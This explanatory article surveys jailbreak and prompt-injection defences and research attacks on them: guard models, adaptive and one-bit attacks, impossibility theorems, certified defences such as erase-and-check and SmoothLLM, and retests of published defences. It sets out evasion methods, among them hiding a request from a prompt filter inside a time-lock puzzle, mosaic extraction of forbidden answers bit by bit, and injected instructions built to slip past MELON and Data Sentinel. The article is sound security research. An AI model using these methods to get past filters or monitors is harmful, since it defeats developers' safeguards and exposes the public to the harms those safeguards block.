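# Attacks on jailbreak defences: how safeguards built against earlier attacks are broken in turn

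## How jailbreak defences work and what it means to attack one

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model give help that its developer intended it to refuse, such as writing malware or giving instructions for chemical weapons. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train models to refuse these requests, but users found they could still get answers by presenting a request as fiction, formatting it oddly or encoding it. Developers then put further safeguards around the model, and attackers tried to break those too.

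Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user defying the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public, and a prompt injection as an outsider attacking a particular user, for instance by getting an assistant to leak private files. However, OWASP, a software-security foundation, counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, and Luo and Han (2026) follow it in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Researchers attack both kinds of defence with much the same tools, so results on one are relevant to the other. But an injector usually controls only a fragment of what the model reads, whereas a jailbreaker writes the whole message.

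### Where a defence can sit

The easiest place to add a defence is the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation, where the developer can remind the model what to refuse. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model itself using examples of harmful requests and refusals, often including known attacks. Other defences use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. A monitor can check these for patterns that accompany harmful requests, and some methods alter the computation while the model is generating its answer.

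A guard model is a separate classifier, often a smaller AI system, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An output guard can catch attacks that an input guard misses, because a heavily disguised request may still produce a plainly harmful answer.

Any of these defences can be stateless, meaning that it works on one exchange with no record of earlier ones. A stateful defence also uses earlier requests. It can detect that one account has triggered the input guard four hundred times in one morning, and the operator can then close the account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the AI developer's account of the safeguards on one of its models, describes retrospective analysis of misuse patterns alongside safety training and classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists monitoring end users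 among the measures that this industry body's members use or research.

Surveys classify jailbreak defences differently. Luo and Han group them into six stages, from training to the output guard. *SoK* (2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", separates detection, which only flags a problem, from mitigation, which intervenes to neutralise it. *SoK* (2026), another survey, sorts defences by stage and emphasises that many add considerable computation during training or with every answer.

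A safeguard pipeline runs several defences in sequence. It relies on defence in depth, which means combining imperfect safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and missed them independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. Independence is doubtful, because an attacker can look for an input that defeats all three together. Luo and Han tested 19 existing attacks and 15 defences and found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. Nasr and colleagues, who tuned their attacks to each defence, concluded that stacking more filters does not solve the underlying problem. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of attacker.

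### Two conditions at once

Fooling a guard is not enough to defeat a defended system. The input must pass every guard and still draw a useful harmful answer from the model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, write the attacker's aim as a single probability: that the defence passes the prompt and a judge finds the response harmful. With several guards, and a limit on queries like the one in *DualBreach* (2025), the aim becomes a constrained search:

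Choose x to maximise Pr[H(y) = 1], where y ~ M(x),

subject to Gᵢ(x, y) = pass for every i from 1 to k, and n ≤ B.

Here x is the input and M is the model, including its safety training. The response y can vary from run to run, and ~ means that y is drawn at random from what M produces for x. H(y) is 1 if the response gives real help with the harmful goal and 0 if it does not, so a refusal scores 0. Gᵢ is the verdict of the i-th of k guards. An input guard uses only x, while an output guard also uses y. The attacker sends n queries, and B is the query budget, reached when the money runs out or the operator closes the account.

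A jailbreak has to get a harmful request past the guard in a form the model can still understand. A blunt request for a weapon is clear to the model, but the guard stops it, so the attacker has to disguise it. Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but reorganise the information that expresses it, so that the model can still recover the task while generating. A model that is more capable than its guard is open to such attacks because it may be able to decode a request that the guard cannot.

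*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) attacks JBShield, a defence that examines a model's activations and raises an alarm only when it finds two signals together, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. The attack suppressed the model's tendency to refuse while also avoiding the detector, and it did better than attacks that targeted only the detector or only refusal. In one setting, the harmful-content signal fired on just 1 of 45 generated inputs, and the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Requiring both signals was presumably intended to limit false alarms, but it also let an attacker escape detection by hiding only one of them.

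### Static tests, adaptive attacks and moving second

A static test runs a fixed list of old attacks against a defence and counts how many work. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat.

Adaptive attacks can be confused with dynamic ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack "dynamic" if it repeatedly queries the target and changes according to the responses. By that definition, a fixed prompt written after studying a defence's design is static, although it is adaptive in the sense of Nasr and colleagues. An attack can also be dynamic without being adaptive. Researchers often run a general-purpose optimiser against a new defence without tailoring it to that defence, and Nasr and colleagues consider this too weak a test even though the optimiser responds to feedback.

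The attacker has the advantage of moving second. The defender has to commit to a rule before seeing the inputs it will face, and the attacker can then study or probe the rule and choose an input on which it fails. Security therefore depends on the worst input an attacker can find, while a static test measures an average over a fixed list that the defender may have used to build the defence. Training a guard on that list can bring the measured attack success rate close to zero without changing how the guard handles similar inputs.

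The range of possible inputs makes language models harder to defend than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on image classifiers usually limited the attacker to tiny changes, such as altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness scale. Defenders could therefore state which attacks they were defending against. With language models, nearly any text is a legitimate attack, so no list comes close to covering the possibilities.

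In tests, defences fail much more often against adaptive attacks than against static ones. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), researchers ran two adaptive attacks against a standard guard model and a defence that retrieves safety rules from memory. A guard that had almost never failed against a static attack failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attack on each of several prompt-injection defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that 20-point difference may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers measured static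 attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable.

A successful attack need not be final, because a company that runs its own service can retrain a guard afterwards. A static defence does not allow this, since by definition it does not change in response to attacks made on it after release.

### What the attacker can see

How hard the search is depends on what comes back from each query, and researchers usually distinguish three levels of access.

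An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. It helps less with text than with images because words are discrete, and Nasr and colleagues still find gradient methods unreliable.

An attacker with access to scores cannot look inside the defence but receives numbers, such as the guard's confidence that a request is harmful. If changing a word lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.95, the change helped, so the attacker can keep it and try another.

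One-bit feedback removes that guidance, because the attacker learns only whether the guard blocked the request. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) explain that against a strong guard, every small variation on a failed attack also fails, so the attacker can't tell which variation came closer. Their automated attack overcame this difficulty, which many researchers had considered substantial protection. It used one bit per query and defeated guards including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

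Scores and one-bit feedback are both forms of black-box access, in which attackers see only a system's responses. Attackers can sometimes overcome the limits of this access with a transfer attack, in which they develop an input on a substitute system they control and then use it on the real one.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. This assumption is right for testing whether a defence is sound, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary criminals will succeed. Davies and colleagues note that their attack took months of research, while the classifiers they beat were meant to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets.

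### What the numbers count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack works, and the choice between the two can greatly change the result. Luo and Han describe one version that averages over all attempts and another that counts a harmful request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. The second can rise sharply with N. In their baseline test, they sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older open model called Vicuna, and 58% succeeded within 5 tries each and 98% within 80.

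Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless or useless. An attack may fool both the guard and the judge. A defence that uses the same judge as its output filter would get a perfect score by construction.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. A low attack success rate means little without it, since a model that refuses every request would also have a low attack success rate. The safety index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduces in *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Yin and colleagues' defence cut the success rate of one family of code-based attacks from 15.2% to 0.1% and blocked about 2% of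 harmless requests. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would block 20,000 of them. Companies sometimes accept more false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin" that makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through.

A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only a few. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The difference matters because most serious projects involve many steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to find a new one whenever the old one stops working. Anthropic suspected in June 2026 that no provider could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak.

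A draft scale from Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by its reach, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a defence stops 99% of jailbreak attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts in a row fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who makes 300 attempts, which could take an afternoon, therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

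The 1% figure is realistic. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance of a single attempt at chemical misuse succeeding at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 213 of them for a 95% chance of success against the first model and about 51 against the second.

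Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. A deterministic guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, so sending that input 300 times amounts to one attempt. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% may mean that every request fails 99 times in 100, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. Luo and Han's baseline tests on Claude Sonnet 4 look more like the second case. With five tries per request, 5% of the plain requests got through, or about 1% per try. At that rate, 56% would have got through within 80 independent tries, but only 9% did.

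Stateful defences lower the attacker's odds further because failed attempts can lead to a ban. Davies and colleagues ran their attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that the repeated flags would probably have got standard accounts banned. They therefore recommend monitoring across batches of requests. However, an adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next input, so attempt 300 may have a much better chance of success than attempt 1. The formula shows why a small chance of success per attempt matters over many attempts, but it cannot predict how long a particular system will last.

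Each kind of evidence about jailbreak defences is useful for a different question. Mathematical proofs can show whether any filter of a given kind could stop every attack, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Retests of published defences show whether a good score holds up when the attacker knows the design, and laboratory attacks on pipelines show whether extra layers restore that score. Researchers have to run several rounds of attack and repair to find out whether repairs make the next attack harder or merely different. Tests of companies' deployed systems measure how many hours, queries and dollars a successful attack takes. Public cases are the least controlled evidence, but only they show what people outside the laboratory did and how companies responded.

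## What mathematical results say about filters

Computer scientists have proved impossibility results, which give conditions under which every filter of some type must fail on at least one input, and certificates, which give conditions under which a particular filter cannot fail. These results are compatible because their conditions differ, so a developer needs to know which conditions a real chatbot meets.

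### Filtering by meaning

A computer can check text for banned phrases without error, since this depends only on the text's form. Developers usually care about meaning, such as whether a piece of code is malware. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably classify text by its meaning.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any algorithm that decides, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every calculation, whether it will finish, so no filter can classify all programs of this form correctly.

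Real models produce outputs of limited length on computers with limited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden text and nothing else, exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. (*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on guardrails from a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem.) If the developer caps the length of outputs, a perfect filter does exist, because in principle it could hold a complete list of the forbidden texts. That list would be too long for anyone to write, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of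 words) allows about 10^470 different outputs of just 100 tokens.

The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in ordinary use, although an attacker will look for the errors. Amer and colleagues suggest controlling actions instead of text where possible. If the harm is a specific action, such as sending a payment, a monitor that intercepts every action can block exactly that one without predicting what any program will do. This does not help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon.

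Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden if the user can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second. A user who held that code could request the forbidden text in encoded form, receive the innocuous text and decode it. A filter that checks only the output cannot rule this out, so it has to block the innocuous text too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

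This result is more limited than it seems. To write a code that turns a particular recipe into a particular poem, the user would already need to have the recipe. A general-purpose cipher can be written without the recipe, but its output usually looks like gibberish. A filter can block gibberish, though it would also refuse some legitimate requests. The theorem also does not cover filters that read the prompt along with the output.

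### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

A filter can judge every text correctly and still fail to prevent harm. An attacker can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and then assemble them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Backup software also commonly includes a function that encrypts files, so if a filter checks the request for that function on its own, nothing in that exchange justifies blocking it.

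They consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to work out the forbidden answer but report only its first binary digit, then asks for each later digit in a new conversation. At 8 digits per character, a 1,000-character answer takes 8,000 questions. The attack works only if nothing screens the questions and the model can work out the same forbidden answer each time.

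Mosaic attacks also require the attacker to know how the pieces fit together. Any chatbot will output any letter of the alphabet, for example, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think developers have to assess the practical risk case by case.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) treats the problem as information leakage, meaning how much an attacker learns about a forbidden question from all the permitted answers together. In its automated attack, one model splits the forbidden question into innocent ones, puts them to the target model and combines the answers. The paper also presents a defence that randomises responses to keep leakage below a set limit, but a stricter limit makes the system less useful to everyone.

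### A filter weaker than the model

A cipher leaves visible gibberish, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* how to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. This condition is realistic because filters have to decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length (*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, 2026).

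The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q for two secret primes p and q.

Someone who knows p and q can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help. Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow route takes ten squarings, while the shortcut reduces 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and then computes 2^4. Both give 16. When t is one billion and the primes are large, the slow route takes a billion steps and the shortcut takes a few thousand.

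The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from s. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. Language models write by choosing each token at random, weighted by probability. The attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and feeds it these bits in place of its random numbers, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
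3. The filter checks the prompt. To tell it from an innocent one, the filter would have to solve the puzzle, and it does not have time.
4. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The filter can block these attacks only by blocking innocent prompts as well. The proof assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for the hidden bits, that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and that the puzzle is slow to solve. A large quantum computer would solve this version quickly.

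Step 4 is the least realistic. Ordinary chatbots do not search their users' messages for time-lock puzzles, so Ball and colleagues construct a model that does, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that fast prompt filters cannot protect every possible model, but not that any model now in use has this weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have repeatedly led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Attackers already exploit a cruder form of the gap between filter and model by disguising prompts in ways that the filter cannot decode.

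Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, which is easier to dispute. They construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But they also construct the standard of harm, which counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden message that the standard can decode and the filter cannot. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the model and the standard are communicating through a covert channel. A model that did this in response to innocent prompts would already fail their basic requirement that a system behave properly when nobody is attacking it.

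Villa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result. If a model reliably meets one criterion, such as usefulness, and a filter reliably enforces another, such as harmlessness, and both withstand attack, then the combination also withstands attack. The difficulty then lies in building such a filter, which they accept may have to be about as complex as the model. Their objection does not affect the theorem about prompt filters.

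Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, these defences cannot make every prompt safe. Each prompt has a harm score, and prompts scoring below a threshold τ are safe. The theorem assumes that prompts form a continuous space, that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged. Some prompt then scores exactly τ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the defence does not alter those neighbours, it cannot alter this prompt either, so the score stays at τ. If the score also rises steeply enough, some prompts remain above τ after rewriting.

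Text is not continuous, however, and a defence that refuses makes the sort of jump that the theorem excludes. In the paper's version for finite sets of prompts, a defence that makes every prompt safe must rewrite some different prompts identically, and so loses information. This loss is hardly a problem for a filter that answers every harmful request with the same refusal.

None of these theorems measures how hard it is to find an attack on a real system. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can identify every computer virus, but virus scanners are still worth running. Under these theorems, a filter is imperfect whether its flaw takes ten minutes or ten years to find, although the second filter is much better. The effort needed to find a flaw requires separate analysis, such as the one Davies and colleagues give for their one-bit attack.

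### Two certificates

A certified defence covers only one precisely defined class of attacks, but it holds against every attack in that class, including those nobody has invented yet.

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) present erase-and-check, a defence against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request, often as a string of nonsense at the end. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end one by one and runs a safety filter on the original prompt and on every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker has added 15 tokens, the version with 15 deletions is the plain harmful request. So if the filter recognises the plain request, the defence also blocks the disguised one, however cleverly the attacker chose the tokens. In symbols:

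Pr[D(P + α) = block] ≥ Pr[F(P) = block] for every α of at most d tokens.

Here P is a harmful request, α is the added string, F is the safety filter, D is the whole defence, and d is the largest number of tokens D deletes. Developers can calculate the guarantee by testing F on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. A filter based on Meta's Llama 2 model caught 92% of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 in its test set.

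The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For up to 20 tokens at the end, the defence makes 21 checks, one on the original prompt and 20 on shortened versions. If the added tokens could be anywhere, it has to try every combination of deletions. For up to 2 added tokens in a prompt that is 50 tokens long when it arrives, that means

1 + 50 + (50 × 49)/2 = 1,276 checks.

To cover deletions of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the same prompt, the filter would need more than 100 trillion checks. When Kumar and colleagues tested the small classifier on one graphics processor, checking a prompt took an average of 0.32 seconds with up to 2 deletions anywhere and 28 seconds with up to 6.

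Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every check wrongly flagged harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the defence would block about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 72% with 1,276. Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, and the measured results were much better. With up to 20 deletions from the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts. The small classifier passed 99.2% even with up to 6 deletions anywhere, probably because its training included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

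The guarantee covers only added tokens. An attacker who translates the request or turns it into a story changes the request itself, so deleting tokens may not recover anything the filter can detect.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that changing 10% of the characters in a nonsense string usually breaks the attack. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful and returns one of the responses that agrees with the majority.

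Its certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if k or more characters of the added string change and works otherwise. From k, the lengths of the prompt and the string, and the share of characters changed, Robey and colleagues calculate a, the probability that one altered copy gets a safe response. The defence holds if at least half the copies do:

Pr[defence holds] = Σ C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

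C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and a = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. Against a sturdier attack with a = 0.4, it holds only 37% of the time, because voting makes the more common result even more likely.

GCG is an automated method for finding nonsense strings that jailbreak a model. In tests on two open models, SmoothLLM cut the share of harmful requests for which GCG worked from 98% and 51% to below 1%. Against PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on two of the models tested. SmoothLLM also has to run the model once for each altered copy of the prompt, and the alterations make the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, one model's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

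Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that real attacks are rarely k-unstable. Their weaker assumption allows an attack a small chance of surviving k or more changes, and they estimate the resulting guarantee from data on known attacks. This makes the guarantee more believable, but a new attack may not behave like those in the data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general.

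### The order of play

An attacker gains nothing by moving second when the attack is in the class a certificate covers, but outside that class the order of moves can decide the outcome. Suppose a defender has two filters but can run only one on each request, because running both would cost too much or block too many harmless requests. Filter A stops only attack 1, and filter B stops only attack 2. An attacker who knows which filter is running always wins by picking the attack it misses. If the defender could see the attack before choosing a filter, the defender would always win.

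A defender who must move first can do better by choosing a filter at random. If two filters each stop one of two attacks, and each runs half the time, either attack fails half the time, even if the attacker knows the odds. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a similar example for classifiers. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that in their version of the game, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. In their test on a standard set of images, a randomised classifier was 55% accurate under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a classifier trained on attacks.

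The advantage depends on hiding the choice. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows for a related security game that if the attacker learns the result of the draw before acting, the defender does no better than with the best fixed choice. An attacker who can try again also wears the advantage down:

| How the defender picks a filter | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 10 |
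|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawn once and kept secret | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawn again for every attempt | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

If the defender keeps the same secret filter, the first blocked attempt reveals which one it is. Redrawing the filter at random for each attempt lets the attacker repeat one attack until it meets a filter that doesn't block it.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences whose internals the attacker can see, partly because it makes a defence harder to test. Randomness also helps attackers who keep trying. SmoothLLM, for example, makes new random changes each time a prompt is submitted, so an attack that it stops 99.4% of the time has a 47% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries.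 An operator who relies on randomness therefore also has to limit retries.

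## Retests of published defences by attackers who know the design

Researchers who publish a defence usually report a low attack success rate against it. Others can check that figure by studying the design, building an attack tailored to it and measuring the rate again. Researchers did this with image classifiers several years before chatbots needed defences.

### The precedent from image classifiers

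Adversarial examples are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers struggled to build classifiers that would label these images correctly, so by 2017 some were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. One added an extra category for altered images to a network that reads handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with the extra category included, and it worked every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

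A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them seemed strong only because they deprived the attacker of useful gradients. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual method could no longer find them. For example, a defence might pass each image through a clean-up step g before the classifier f, where g has no usable gradient. Because g changes the image very little, the attacker can run it as normal but treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient:

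∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x), because g(x) ≈ x.

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

Defenders responded by running adaptive attacks on their own work, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences and broke them all, generally with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the new defence. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on how well the attack is designed, and a defender's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that others will fail too.

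One approach held up better. In adversarial training, the developer searches for damaging changes to each training image and trains the network to label the changed images correctly. The strongest version repeats the search against the current network throughout training:

Choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x is an image with correct label y, δ is a change within a fixed limit, and L measures the network's error. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way, it still classified 47% of a standard set of small images correctly. Four of the defences they broke fell to between 0% and 9% on the same images with the same limit. The trained network still got about half the images wrong, whether because of the attack or because it would have been wrong anyway, and the training protects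 mainly against the kind of change that the developer searched for. Text has no natural limit like the one on δ.

### The first adaptive jailbreaks

The model R2D2 illustrates this difference. Its developers trained it against a constantly refreshed supply of the nonsense strings that GCG produces, which is close to the method that worked for images. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) got it to comply with all 50 of their harmful requests. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing an example of the behaviour the attacker wanted, and training on GCG strings had given it little protection against them.

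Andriushchenko and colleagues tailored their attack to each model but not to each request. Where a model's interface showed the probabilities of possible next words, they added a string to the request and changed it at random, keeping each change that made a compliant opening more likely. Against a small version of Meta's Llama 2, their written prompt alone never worked. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting each search from a string that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The interface for Anthropic's Claude models did not show probabilities, but it let users write the start of the model's reply, which was enough to reach 100% on several versions.

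These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The results do show that success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker has looked for the target's particular weakness. No single method broke every model, but each model had a weakness that some fairly simple method could exploit.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues carried out the broadest retest of defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nicholas Carlini, an author of all three image studies. They describe every attack as a loop with four steps:

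1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score each candidate by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of proposing, and start again.

The attackers carried out these steps differently. The gradient attacker was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used against only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed an input, received the response and a score, and then proposed another. Training adjusted its parameters to favour inputs that scored well. It also received the description of the method from each defence's paper. In the search attack, one language model wrote variations on earlier candidates and another rated the results from 1 to 10, which provided guidance that one-bit feedback lacks. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

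The 12 defences fall into four families:

**Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers. Standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two, but the search attack succeeded 95% of the time or more on most models. Reinforcement learning attacks defeated RPO on 98% of harmful requests, and gradient-based attacks did so on 96%.

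Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating the developer's instructions to the model.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filtering defences that use a detector separate from the main model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search attack beat PIGuard in 71% of cases and each of the other three in at least 90%.

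Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and flags the accompanying text as suspicious if the model doesn't. The attack let the model repeat the key but redefined the task, so that the model did the attacker's job while appearing to do the user's. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence's design. With that information, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

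Most of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection. The study is strong evidence that static tests mislead, but Nasr and colleagues tested only two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, as jailbreak defences. Neither is a guard model, a type of defence that other researchers have attacked separately.

### What the paired numbers measure

The figures for eight of the defences come from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent handles simulated emails, calendars and messages while an attacker plants instructions in them. The table shows results on two models, with each of seven of these defences and with no defence. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. "Static" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still carried out.

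| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
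| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

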